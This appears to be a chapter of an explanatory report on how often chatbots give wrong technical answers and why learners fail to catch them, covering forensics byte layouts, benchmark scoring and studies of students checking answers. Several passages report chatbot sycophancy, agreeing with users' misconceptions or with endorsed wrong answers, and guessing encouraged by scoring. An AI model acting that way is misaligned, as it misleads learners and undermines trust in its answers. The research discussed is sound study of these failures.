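*DFIR-Metric* (Cherif, Bisztray and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct successor to the tests in the last section. This forensic benchmark has 700 multiple-choice questions drawn from professional certifications and official documents, 150 investigation puzzles, and 500 disk and memory cases from the US standards institute's programme for testing forensic tools. Cherif and colleagues ran 14 models on it and introduced a score to tell models apart when their accuracy is close to zero. That score would be unnecessary if the models passed most of the test, so at least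 some of the practical tasks must have been very hard for them.

### How the rates compare

| Study | Model | What counts as one failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deutsch and Oca, mechanics | GPT-5.1 | A wrong letter | 24% |
| Deutsch and Oca, electricity and magnetism | GPT-5.1 | A wrong letter | 43% |
| Tufino and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash | A wrong choice, with working shown | 3% |
| Tufino and colleagues | GPT-5.2, reasoning off | A wrong choice, with working shown | 27% |
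| Gupta and colleagues | Five models up to o1-preview | A dialogue with a wrong final answer | 11% |
| Gupta and colleagues | Five models up to o1-preview | A dialogue with any error | 43% |
| Herklotz and colleagues | GPT-4 | A comment with any error | 7% |
| Liu and colleagues | Mostly Claude Sonnet 4.6 | A conversation with incorrect content | 10% |
| Jajodia and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | A question without a right answer | 18% |
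| Jajodia and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | An incident with any such question | 68% |

The lowest rate of all, 0.1%, comes from a trial of LearnLM, Google's model for teaching, in which human tutors supervised the chatbot.

None of these studies tested GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, so their percentages can't be read as error rates for the chatbots in use in December 2026. The percentages are probably too high for standard material typed in as text. Jajodia and colleagues measured a gain of 23 percentage points between GPT-4o and GPT-5, and reasoning alone raised GPT-5.2's score by about 12 points in the relative-motion test. In the algebra dialogues, however, GPT-4o did better than the later o1-preview on both final answers and complete correctness.

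Measurements also go out of date quickly. Google withdrew the version of Gemini 3 Pro used in the relative-motion test less than four months after releasing it, before the results were published. Uneven performance has persisted longer than any particular score. GPT-4 in 2023, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 all averaged excellent scores on some questions and failed others completely. For a learner judging the answer to one particular question, this unevenness matters more than the average score.

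### Facts that appear once or never

A model can't work out an arbitrary fact, such as the pet's birthday in the earlier example. Kalai and colleagues turned this into a proof about the first stage of training.

One argument for why language models generate false statements starts with a quiz that mixes true statements with equally plausible false ones. A program has to label each statement as true or false. A language model can do this by labeling a statement true if it assigns the statement a high enough probability, and false otherwise. A model that hardly ever generated false statements would have to give them very low probabilities, so it would also do well in the quiz. But no program can do well in a quiz about birthdays it has never seen, since nothing distinguishes the true date from the false ones. The model must therefore sometimes generate false statements. Apart from some correction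 terms, its rate of false statements is at least twice its error rate in the quiz.

The proof also gives a way to estimate the error rate. For facts without a pattern, the share that appears exactly once in the training text is a good indication of how many are missing. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this first stage. The result assumes that the model's probabilities match the text it learned from. It doesn't cover later training, in which developers can teach a model to answer "I don't know".

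Like birthdays, many byte-level details can't be worked out from other facts. A FAT32 directory entry stores a file's attributes at offset 0x0B only because a designer chose that position. Thousands of pages repeat that offset, so a model has many chances to learn it, but the layout of an old camera's settings file may be in only one forum post. Forensic material is scarce in general, and *Digital Forensics in the Age of Large Language Models* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes data from real incidents as hard to obtain and often limited to certain kinds of case. The paper makes this point about AI systems trained specially for forensics, but a general-purpose model can't learn from unpublished cases either.

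### Scoring that rewards a guess

The rarity of some facts explains why a model hasn't learned them, but not why it answers questions about them anyway. Kalai and colleagues attribute this guessing to benchmarks that give points only for right answers.

A model that has no idea which of the 256 possible values a byte should have scores zero if it declines to answer, but an average of 1/256 of a point if it guesses at random. Over thousands of questions, a developer who selects for high scores will favour a model that guesses over one that declines.

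Kalai and colleagues propose penalizing wrong answers, so that a guess raises a model's expected score only when the model is likely enough to be right. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses *k* points, and the model is right with probability *p*, a guess earns *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) on average. This is more than zero only when *p* is greater than *k*/(*k* + 1). With a penalty of three points, a model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure, and with nine points, only if it is more than 90% sure.

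One classroom result fits this account. Liu and colleagues recruited 200 college students to try ten of the chatbots, half of them with hidden extra instructions. One instruction was to claim no more than the evidence supported and to state uncertainty when the evidence ran out. Incorrect content appeared in 10.3% of conversations without the extra instructions and 2.1% with them. If the errors had all come from missing knowledge, an instruction could have reduced them only by making the model answer less often or more cautiously. But the chatbots were also instructed to give less information at a time, and shorter replies, which have less room for errors, may explain part of the drop.

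### Text pieces that cut through bytes

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are common words, parts of words or short runs of characters. The model works with a number for each token rather than with the letters themselves.

The tokenizer that OpenAI published for GPT-4 separates digits from letters and puts at most three digits in a token. The first six bytes of the NOTES.TXT entry in the last section, written without spaces, are `4E4F54455320`. A person who knows hexadecimal cuts this into pairs:

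`4E | 4F | 54 | 45 | 53 | 20`

GPT-4's tokenizer cuts it like this:

`4 | E | 4 | F | 544 | 553 | 20`

The token 544 contains one whole byte and the first half of the next, and 553 contains the second half of that byte and all of the one after. To find the byte at a given offset, the model has to reconstruct the pairs from what it has learned about each token's spelling, then count them. It often succeeds, but it has an extra chance to make a mistake that a person working by hand doesn't have. Spaces stop digits from different bytes running together, which is one good reason to keep them when pasting a hexdump.

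None of the studies above measured how many errors come from tokens. Tokens can't be the main reason GPT-4 failed with the heartbeat packet, because Scanlon and colleagues found that GPT-4 picked out the right field but misinterpreted it.

### Arithmetic without a calculator

A model that multiplies without a tool predicts the digits of the answer from left to right. People multiply on paper from right to left, because a carry from the small digits can change the large ones. A model that writes out intermediate steps avoids some of this difficulty, but it can still get digits wrong, and these errors don't make the answer look less tidy.

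Disk forensics involves a lot of such sums. FAT32 gives files space in clusters, which are groups of sectors, and numbers the clusters from 2. Suppose a disk has 32 reserved sectors, then two tables of 1,000 sectors each, then the clusters, with 8 sectors in each. A file that begins in cluster 5 starts at this sector:

32 + 2 × 1,000 + (5 − 2) × 8 = 2,056

With 512 bytes in a sector, that is byte 1,052,672, or 0x101000.

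A chatbot could get this wrong in two ways. It could use the right formula but multiply 2,056 by 512 incorrectly. Or it could fail to account for the numbering starting at 2, calculate 32 + 2,000 + 5 × 8 = 2,072 with no arithmetic error, and send the learner to 0x103000. The learner would find data there, but it would be two clusters too far along and might belong to another file. Deutsch and Oca describe the same two kinds of error in earlier tests on mechanics problems, where some came from faulty arithmetic and others from a false assumption that the model carried through its later steps.

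### Two versions in one answer

Formats change, and old descriptions stay online. A model trained on manuals for several versions of a format can combine correct details from two versions into a description that fits neither. GPT-4 made a similar mistake when it showed one chi-squared formula and explained the other.

*From Profiling to Optimization* (2025) describes two files that are easy to confuse in this way. GCC, which turns source code into executable programs, can record which parts of a program ran. It writes a "notes" file when it builds the program, and the program writes a "data" file when it runs. Both files begin with a four-byte identifier and a four-byte version stamp, but the notes file has an additional four-byte field. A lesson that gave the notes layout for a data file would be right about the first eight bytes, but could put everything after the extra field four bytes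 too late.

GCC also stores numbers in the computer's byte order. Some computers write 1,000 as `E8 03 00 00` and others as `00 00 03 E8`. Someone who reads the first version in the second order gets 3,892,510,720. The identifier at the start of the file shows which order was used, and software also checks the version stamp. A learner reading the file by eye with a chatbot's table may not check either one.

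### What tools can remove

Running code and looking up documents each deal with some of these causes and leave others alone.

| Cause of the error | Does running code remove it? | Does looking up a document remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rare fact | Only if the program can read the fact from a file | Yes, if the document contains it |
| Guessing | Only if the chatbot runs the code instead of guessing | Only if the chatbot looks instead of guessing |
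| Tokens that cut through bytes | Yes, if the program reads the original file | No |
| Arithmetic slip | Yes, if the formula is right | No |
| Mixed versions | Sometimes, if the program rejects the wrong version | Yes, if the document covers the right version |
| Misread drawing | Rarely | No |

In *LLM-assisted Generation of Pseudo-C2 Servers for IoT Malware Dynamic Analysis* (2026), researchers tried to use a language model to extract details from malware, including a magic number, which is a fixed value that identifies a format or protocol. The model worked through Ghidra, a program for examining compiled code, but its connection to Ghidra had no way to fetch the constant stored at a given address, so it failed to find the magic number. After the researchers added that function, the model got every item right, which suggests that it had failed because of missing data rather than poor reasoning.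 A chatbot can likewise lack data it needs when a learner describes a file in words or pastes only part of it.

Models with access to tools can still use them badly. All the models Jajodia and colleagues tested could run forensic programs, but wrong commands were among the main reasons both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 failed. The most common reason was that an early failure caused later ones. For example, a model that couldn't extract a malicious PDF from a recording of network traffic couldn't answer questions about its contents.

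Giving a chatbot a document can fail in a similar way. For the quartile task in Munich, the teaching platform had supplied GPT-4 with the instructors' solution, so it did not need to recall a rare fact or calculate anything. It still used the values from the earlier table in 34 comments, almost half of its comments on that task.

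## Why can a novice not simply check the answer?

Web search and code execution remove only some of a chatbot's errors, so somebody still has to check the answer. But checking requires knowledge that a novice lacks. Suppose a learner asks which attribute byte an ordinary FAT32 file should have, and the chatbot replies 0x4C. To see that this is wrong, the learner would have to know which of the eight flags should be on, and that is what they were asking.

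*Claude for Excel is Transformative for Basic Spreadsheet Modeling and Analysis* (2026) raises the worry that a beginner may be unable to evaluate a spreadsheet model built by an AI and will have to take its results on trust. People learn to evaluate such models by struggling to build their own, which is the work the AI now does for them.

The problem is much older than chatbots. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman traces it to Plato's *Charmides*, where Socrates asks whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one.

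### A novice and two experts

Goldman imagines a novice who hears two self-proclaimed experts contradict each other. Scientists can judge a colleague by comparing the colleague's claims with their own opinions. The novice has no opinions on the subject, or none firm enough to use, and so can only look for evidence about the speakers. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* agrees that novices have little hope of settling such a dispute for themselves, but it is not optimistic about judging the speakers instead.

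Goldman doubts that trust in experts has to be blind. He calls a statement esoteric if the novice can't judge whether it is true, and exoteric if the novice can. An esoteric statement can later become exoteric. He gives the example of a prediction that there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130. Ordinary people in 2000 couldn't judge whether this was true, but anyone on the street in Santa Fe that day will be able to see for themselves. Similarly, only a technician may know which repair will fix an air conditioner, but anyone can tell afterwards whether it works. If someone is repeatedly right before other people can check, those people can infer that the person knows something they don't.

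A learner can check some of a chatbot's claims within seconds. One who can't tell in advance whether a command will list the files in a folder can run it and look. But the learner might finish the lesson without finding out whether 0x4C really marks an ordinary file, because the exercise works either way.

Goldman sets aside the possibility that the novice becomes an expert. A learner is trying to become one, and should get better at judging answers over time. But if the learner also learns the field from the chatbot, much of the knowledge they later use to judge its answers will have come from the chatbot itself.

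### Goldman's five sources of evidence

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a novice might use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and other appraisals, signs of bias, and the experts' track records. Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, surveys the strategies people use with familiar sources and argues that chatbots present a new challenge. Agreement needs a longer discussion below, but the other four kinds of evidence also work less well for a chatbot than for a person.

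A novice who can't follow an argument may still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman accepts this as a sign of superior knowledge, though not a conclusive one. He is more wary of quick, smooth replies, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give them too. A chatbot writes smoothly about nearly everything, even when it is wrong. It also usually has no opponent, and if a learner asks it to argue against its own answer, the same model produces both sides.

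A chatbot's closest equivalent to a credential is its benchmark score. A high score is a good reason to choose one chatbot over another, but it is weaker evidence about a single answer than a person's diploma would be. Someone who can explain the Heartbleed attack in detail can probably recognise a heartbeat record, but GPT-4 explained the attack well and still misread the packet in all 100 trials.

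As an example of bias, Goldman cites a 1999 study of cancer drug research, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of studies with nonprofit sponsors and 5% of those with drug company sponsors. Chatbots can be biased even though they have no financial interest in a technical answer, because developers train them partly on users' approval. This encourages sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. Many companies train their models this way, so consulting a rival's chatbot may not remove the bias.

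Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. A learner could keep one by counting how often the chatbot's commands and programs work, but this would count every silent error, such as the 0x4C, as a success. A good record also encourages people to stop checking. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), one regular AI user said "I become mindless" once a system was clearly doing a good job.

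### Comparing the answer with what one believes

The easiest way to check an answer is to compare it with what one already knows. An electrician learning Python will notice the mistake if a program multiplies voltage by resistance instead of dividing, and reports that a 12-volt battery drives 72 amps through a 6-ohm resistor. The right answer is 2 amps, and even a rough sense of size is enough to reject 72. A novice in disk forensics has no such sense for attribute bytes, so 0x4C looks as plausible as 0x20.

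This check backfires if the learner's belief is wrong, as with the 30 in the temperature formula. Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) found in *Invisible Saboteurs* that a sycophantic chatbot makes this worse. They asked 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning to improve two programs, each of which trained a model to sort data into two classes and contained four planted errors. The students spent 10 to 15 minutes on each program, one with a sycophantic chatbot and the other with a more corrective one. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1 and received the same list of the student's likely misconceptions, but only the sycophantic one was instructed to go along with them.

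Before and after each session, students rated twelve statements about the program from −100 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). Their ratings of statements they had initially misjudged improved significantly with the corrective chatbot but not with the sycophantic one. Neither chatbot significantly changed their confidence in beliefs that were already right. Students achieved on average 49% of the possible improvement in the program's score with the corrective chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one. The 5% was statistically indistinguishable from no improvement.

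Seventeen of the 24 students did not notice the sycophancy, and the two chatbots received similar ratings for helpfulness and reliability. One student who did worse with the sycophantic chatbot blamed their own questions. Another, who said "When I don't know, I just follow the chatbot," started from a wrong idea, got irrelevant code meant to implement it, and spent several turns trying to make it run.

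The corrective chatbot did not always succeed either. It correctly told one student that a model was overfitting, meaning the model had learned its training examples too closely to do well on new ones. The student disagreed, ignored the advice and later rated the chatbot's reliability as low.

The experiment probably exaggerates the difference between real chatbots. Bo and colleagues encouraged students to begin with their own hypotheses, which gave the sycophantic chatbot more to agree with. They also used the solutions to identify misconceptions, so the corrective chatbot had more information about the student's mistakes than an ordinary chatbot would. The number of statements that students judged correctly did not differ significantly between the two chatbots, but their confidence did differ, so the sycophantic chatbot seems to have left misconceptions in place rather than created many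 new ones.

### How much is agreement worth?

Goldman argues that agreement among many experts proves little if they all get their opinions from the same source. If a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, a thousand of them add no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion. A second opinion helps only if it is more likely to match the first when the first is right than when it is wrong.

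For two chatbots, A and B, that give the same answer, the rule is:

odds that the answer is right = odds that A is right × (chance that B agrees if A is right ÷ chance that B agrees if A is wrong)

Suppose A is right 80% of the time, which is odds of 4 to 1, and B agrees with 90% of A's right answers. The value of B's agreement then depends on how often B repeats A's wrong answers:

| B repeats A's wrong answer | Chance that an answer they share is right |
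|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 80% |
| 30% of the time | 92% |
| 5% of the time | 99% |

In the top row, B's agreement with A gives the learner no additional evidence. In *When experts disagree*, Coady disputes the general principle that opinions that aren't independent add nothing, and says that Goldman's formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. Researchers have less need to settle this in theory for chatbots, because they can measure how often wrong answers coincide.

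### Asking the same chatbot again

When a chatbot favours one wrong answer, as GPT-4 did in the packet test, asking again usually produces the same answer. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed the results of 53 graduate students who had asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models difficult questions 50 times each. On four-option science questions, at least 80% of the full-size model's replies agreed on one option in 77% of cases. In 48% of those cases, the option was wrong. A smaller GPT-4.1 model was less consistent but about as accurate. The questions were hard and the models are now old, so 48% far overestimates the error rate in an ordinary lesson, but the results show that a chatbot can repeat an answer consistently and still be wrong.

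*Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) reports that a newer model, GPT-5.5, attempted 100 questions 20 times each. It got 27 right every time and 25 wrong every time. Its answers to the other 48 were sometimes right and sometimes wrong, so asking again could have revealed a problem.

Asking the same question again may be a less useful check with larger models. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) reports that as models grow, errors that vary from one reply to the next become much rarer, while repeated errors stay about as common or increase. A growing share of the remaining errors are therefore ones that asking again can't reveal.

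### Asking a different chatbot

Different models also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company had more errors in common, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

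Different models probably give the same wrong answers partly because developers train them on much of the same text. If many web pages give the same outdated file layout, several models can learn it. Some wrong answers are also attractive, such as a familiar rule of thumb that is nearly right. Choosing a very different model reduces shared errors but does not eliminate them. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) measured how far 38 models shared wrong answers beyond chance, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. The pairs with the most similar writing patterns averaged 0.17, and the least similar pairs averaged 0.09.

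Asking a different chatbot is still a better check than asking the same one again. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had four models from different developers solve problems independently, then used their most common answer to choose among twelve solutions from one of them. On 30 competition mathematics problems, this method picked a correct solution 57% of the time, compared with 37% for a majority vote among the twelve.

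The four models never all gave the same wrong answer to those problems. They did so on 3% of graduate-level science questions and on 14% of questions in a broad knowledge test, where most questions had ten options. Wrong answers are more likely to coincide when there are only a few to choose from. A byte has 256 possible values, so two chatbots would rarely match by guessing, but they would match if they had learned the same mistake.

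*Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) treats agreement between models as weak evidence of correctness but disagreement as strong evidence that something needs a closer look. In one project that used AI to translate software, researchers discovered the first silently wrong translation when a second model, which they had tried because of cost, disagreed with the original one. A novice who doesn't know which chatbot is right can still use disagreement to find the claims that most need a reference answer.

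It is best to ask the other chatbot the original question without mentioning any answer. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) tested prompts saying that someone endorsed a particular answer. The more expert the endorser, the more the models shifted towards that answer. On medical questions, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy was 54% without an endorsement and fell by as much as 36 percentage points when the endorsed answer was wrong. A learner who writes "my lecturer says it's 0x4C, is that right?" could easily cause the same effect.

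### Looking the answer up

A specification or official table doesn't share a chatbot's errors, but a novice has to find the right one and understand it. Goldman notes that a statement can be esoteric because the novice doesn't know the words, or because the novice understands it but can't tell whether it is true. Technical specifications contain many statements of the first kind.

To check GPT-4's packet answer against IANA's list, a learner must know which byte to look at and how to read hexadecimal. That takes a few minutes to learn, and the learner can then check any record type on the list. Looking up an answer therefore often requires only a small part of the knowledge the learner lacks. Lookup works best for exact values, since a manual may have no single line to compare with an explanation of why a format works as it does.

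### Running the example

Running the chatbot's example is the most promising check in a technical field, because the result doesn't depend on how convincing the explanation was. But the learner has to know what the result should be. In *Who's the Leader?*, Bo, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) point out that programmers can usually check ordinary code fixes by compiling and running tests, but that the best achievable score for a machine-learning model is usually unknown. They gave eight novices a faulty program that scored 0.16 and could reach about 0.32, with ChatGPT to help. The final scores ranged from 0 to 0.28. Students who had scored higher on a short knowledge quiz beforehand got much better results, though eight people are too few to prove much.

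*Looks Fine to Me* shows how checking can fail even in ordinary programming. Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people with at least basic Python skills complete six short tasks with an AI coding agent, a chatbot that edits the program itself. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent error that the built-in checks did not catch. The researchers had warned participants that these checks covered only basic functions.

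Participants fixed the silent error in 28 of the 71 cases with usable results, although in 65 cases they did something beyond the compulsory check, such as running an example or asking the agent to review its code. They produced evidence that could have revealed the error in only 35 cases, and in five of those they saw the evidence without realising what it meant.

One task was to add up a member's bill, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not reveal this error. Testing a $40 charge followed by a $40 refund would reveal it, because the total should be zero and the faulty code would give $40. To think of that test, a participant had to suspect a problem with refunds.

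Beginners fixed 17% of the silent errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the pattern is consistent with the idea that designing a good test takes knowledge of the subject. Confidence was not a reliable sign of a correct solution, since participants rated theirs at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they left the error in place.

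The success rate rose from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three, after participants had seen how well their first solutions worked. Their checks were better targeted and they interpreted the results better, though they did not check more often. The researchers had planted the errors, and some were much easier to find than others, with success rates ranging from 8% to 75% across tasks. The experiment therefore can't show how often people miss errors in general, which the next section covers.

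### Teachers and textbooks make mistakes too

A novice's inability to check answers is no reason to single out chatbots. Novices have always learned from fallible sources, and a student can't easily spot a wrong byte in a textbook either. Goldman's argument doesn't imply that chatbots make more mistakes than teachers.

Students rarely have to catch a textbook's errors alone. Every reader of an edition sees the same sentence, so one expert who spots a mistake can get it corrected for everyone. A chatbot writes its answer for one learner, and perhaps nobody else will read it. A teacher also sees students' later work, which may reveal a false belief, while a chatbot may never be given information about what the learner did with its advice.

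The stronger reply is that a machine can test many technical claims, unlike claims in history or philosophy. Anyone can see whether a command runs or a regular expression matches a particular card number, so a novice needs no expert to check claims like these. The reply holds only partly when the learner has to choose the test, as the refund example shows. It fails for most explanations, for lists that leave something out, and for details that the software ignores, such as the reserved bit in 0x4C.

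Learners can sometimes get around this by testing something other than whether the exercise with 0x4C works. For example, they could save a new text file to a FAT32 memory stick, open the stick in a program that shows raw data, and read the byte at offset 0x0B of the file's directory entry, which will normally be 0x20. This gives them a reference answer, but they first have to know where to look and which byte to doubt.

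## How often do learners notice the errors?

Surveys about chatbot mistakes count only the errors people noticed, because a learner who never doubts an answer can't later report it as wrong. In *An Empirical Study on how Computing Students Interact with Large Language Models* (2026), 84% of respondents had received incorrect or confusing answers. Most of them have evidently noticed an error at some point, but the figure doesn't show what share of the errors they noticed. In the same survey, 35% agreed that they had relied on a chatbot's output without fully understanding it, which makes errors easy to miss.

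Students' descriptions of the errors they caught show the same bias. Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026), in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, asked 63 final-year computer engineering students how they recognise hallucinations. Many said that the answer made no sense or contradicted itself. One student said a chatbot's code for an Arduino, a small programmable circuit board, looked correct but didn't work. Two students said they couldn't identify hallucinations at all. Just under half of the comments described some form of checking, and 30% of those checks consisted of going back to the same chatbot.

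To count the errors learners miss, researchers have to know in advance which answers are wrong. They can collect a chatbot's real mistakes or add errors to the material on purpose, which are called seeded errors. They can then measure a reader's miss rate, the share of wrong answers the reader accepts, and false alarm rate, the share of correct answers the reader rejects. Both rates matter because a reader who rejects every answer misses no errors but also learns nothing from the chatbot.

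### A statistics chatbot with seeded errors

Li, Song and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment that comes closest to how people ordinarily study. In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, they built a chatbot for introductory statistics, put it in a learning environment like that of the online course platform Coursera, and programmed it to make a specific factual error about the topic the learner was studying.

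The 177 participants included college students and adult learners. They worked through practice problems and could ask the chatbot for help when they wanted. They could also use an online textbook and search engines. A button under every reply let them report a problem with it, and the researchers offered a small cash bonus to encourage reports.

Learners had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error, according to Stevens Institute of Technology. Participants who encountered errors got 25 to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60 to 66% for a control group whose chatbot made no errors. Undetected errors also reduced learners' belief in their own ability (self-efficacy). Someone who keeps getting problems wrong because of a false formula may well conclude that they are bad at statistics.

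The study was quasi-experimental, meaning the researchers did not rely on fully random assignment to make the groups comparable. They estimated the effect of the errors with statistical modelling. The groups may have differed in other ways, but those differences would have to be large to explain a gap of at least 30 percentage points.

Non-native English speakers and people with less experience of chatbots were less likely to report errors. The errors lowered practice scores more among women and among people who knew less statistics beforehand. The larger drop among women doesn't mean that they noticed fewer errors, because reporting and practice scores are separate measures. People who knew less statistics probably had larger drops because they had less knowledge to rely on when the chatbot misled them.

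### Noticing an error without reporting it

Learners probably noticed more than 15% of the errors, because reporting an error meant pressing the button after noticing it. Some learners may have sensed that something was wrong, taken the right formula from the textbook and carried on. Others may have had doubts but not felt confident enough to call the chatbot wrong.

The practice scores allow a rough estimate of the share of errors that learners noticed. Suppose learners who noticed an error did as well as the control group, getting about 63% of the problems right, and learners who missed it got none right. To average 27.5%, the midpoint of the reported range, learners must have noticed about 44% of the errors (27.5 / 63). If learners who missed an error still got 15% of the problems right, by luck or from earlier knowledge, the estimate falls to 26%.

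This calculation assumes that learners who notice an error score as well as the control group. They may not, because a learner can know that a formula is wrong without knowing the right one. If they scored lower, the share who noticed could be higher than 44%. A learner could also avoid an error without noticing it, for example by skimming past the false sentence.

### Thirty-eight engineering students and four solutions

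Deutsch and Oca got a very different result from an online survey of engineering students at one institution. They had tested GPT-5.1 on physics questions, and they used four of its solutions in the survey. Each solution consisted of a multiple-choice answer and a brief explanation. The students had to say, without using AI tools, whether it was correct and how confident they were. Thirty-eight completed the survey.

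| Question | GPT-5.1's solution | Students who accepted it | Students who rejected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanics 1 | Wrong | 2 | 36 |
| Mechanics 2 | Correct | 34 | 4 |
| Electricity and magnetism 1 | Wrong | 4 | 34 |
| Electricity and magnetism 2 | Correct | 26 | 12 |

The students made 76 judgements of wrong solutions and accepted six, a miss rate of 7.9%. They also made 76 judgements of correct solutions and rejected 16, a false alarm rate of 21.1%. Twelve of those 16 came from one question, so the false alarm rate may reflect that question as much as the students.

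In one sentence of the paper's results section, Deutsch and Oca write that students were less accurate at rejecting wrong solutions than at accepting correct ones, but the figures they give, 7.9% and 21.1%, show the opposite. They state the comparison correctly in the discussion section, where they suggest that the students may have been somewhat cautious or sceptical.

### Why the two results differ so much

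Learners in the statistics experiment did not report about 85% of the errors, while the engineering students accepted only 8% of the wrong solutions. The two studies differ in at least four ways that could explain the gap.

The engineering students had to give a verdict on every solution, and they had good reason to expect some hallucinations because the survey's background questions had asked how well they could detect them. The statistics learners were there to learn statistics, and although they could report a problem at any time, they did not have to judge each reply. A learner who did nothing therefore missed the error. Herklotz and colleagues add that students are probably not used to considering that what they are told in a classroom may be false.

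Half of the solutions in the survey were wrong. A student guessing between right and wrong with equal odds would have rejected about half of the wrong ones, far more than 15%.

The engineering students also knew more about the subject. To take part, they had to have taken, or be taking, a course in mechanics or in electricity and magnetism. Many could presumably solve the problem themselves and compare answers, whereas the statistics learners were using the chatbot to learn the material it got wrong.

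Finally, the errors differed in how easy they were to find. Each physics solution was right or wrong depending on one letter, and the questions covered basic concepts. In a conversation about statistics, a false statement can appear among several true ones, so the learner has to find it as well as judge it.

The studies differ in all four ways at once, so they can't show how much each difference matters. Other studies show that asking people to look for errors is not enough by itself.

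### Told to look, and still missing it

Dang and Nguyen, in *Distinguishing Fact from Fiction*, studied 211 second-year economics and management students at a British business school. As part of their marked coursework in econometrics, the students had to identify hallucinations in answers from ChatGPT, which was running GPT-3.5. Only 20% succeeded. The students had plenty of resources and training and a stake in the result, as Dang and Nguyen point out in *Student Attitudes and Skills in a World of AI Hallucinations* (2025). (One sentence in that second paper puts the share who failed at 20%, but this must be a slip, because the paper elsewhere gives 20% as the success rate.)

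The task was harder than the one in the engineering survey, where students could be right half the time by guessing between "correct" and "incorrect". Guessing helps little when students have to find the false statement.

Advanced students can do poorly even on yes-or-no judgments. Waldock, Lam and colleagues (2025, *Which curriculum components do medical students find most helpful for evaluating AI outputs?*) showed final-year medical students ten GPT-3.5 answers, five of them wrong, during a revision lecture about eight weeks before their exams. Of the students, 148 agreed to the use of their responses.

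The results for individual questions imply that students rejected, on average, about 71% of the wrong answers but also about 43% of the correct ones, so a rejection was only a modest sign that an answer was wrong. When Waldock and colleagues excluded correct verdicts that students had reached for vague or inaccurate reasons, the median share of correct verdicts fell from 61% to 56%. The response rate fell from 98% on the first question to 59% on the last, so the later results describe a smaller group that may not be typical.

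### An early test with programmers

*Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2023) reports one of the first experiments of this kind. The researchers examined answers that the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, gave to 517 programming questions from Stack Overflow, and found incorrect information in 52% of them. That figure is long out of date, but they also tested whether people noticed the errors, under unusually favourable conditions.

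Twelve people took part. All but one were university students, and most rated themselves as proficient programmers. They had 20 minutes to work through up to eight questions, each with one answer from ChatGPT and one from a human. Five of the eight ChatGPT answers were wrong. Participants could search the web, read documentation and run the code, but they could not look the question up on Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT. They could also skip topics they didn't know.

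The twelve participants failed to identify 39% of ChatGPT's wrong answers. All of them ran code from at least one answer, but they often missed errors that could be found only by running the code or reading long documentation. Seven said that the logical, thorough and readable explanations had persuaded them. Participants could tell which answer came from ChatGPT 81% of the time, so recognising a chatbot's style did not stop them from missing its mistakes.

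The miss rates in these studies cover most of the possible range:

| Study | Participants | Their task | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 177 learners of introductory statistics | Study, and report any problem | About 85% not reported |
| Dang and Nguyen | 211 economics and management students | Find hallucinations in an answer | Missed by 80% of students |
| Kabir and colleagues | 12 people with programming experience | Rate answers, with web search and code allowed | 39% |
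| Waldock and colleagues | 148 final-year medical students | Judge an answer right or wrong | 29% |
| Deutsch and Oca | 38 engineering students | Judge a solution right or wrong | 8% |

Each figure in the table depends on the errors the researchers chose, and a different set could have changed it substantially, so the order shouldn't be read as a ranking of students. Miss rates for the wrong answers in the medical test, for example, ranged from 17% to 41%. A learner studying alone with a chatbot is in much the same position as Li's participants, but has no report button or bonus.

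### When wrong answers are rare

In the engineering survey, students rejected 86 solutions, of which 70 (81%) were wrong. If the chatbot made few mistakes, a much smaller share of the same students' rejections would be right.

Suppose that only 2% of a chatbot's answers are wrong and that a learner has the same miss and false alarm rates as the engineering students. Out of 1,000 answers, 20 are wrong and 980 are correct. The learner rejects 92.1% of the wrong answers (about 18) and 21.1% of the correct ones (about 206). Only 18 of the 224 rejected answers, or about 8%, are wrong.

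The general formula, where *w* is the share of answers that are wrong, *m* is the miss rate and *f* is the false alarm rate, is:

share of rejections that are right = *w*(1 − *m*) ÷ [*w*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *w*)*f*]

With the engineering students' rates, it gives these results:

| Share of the chatbot's answers that are wrong | Rejected answers that are really wrong | Accepted answers that are wrong |
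|---|---|---|
| 50% | 81% | 9% |
| 10% | 33% | 1.1% |
| 2% | 8% | 0.2% |

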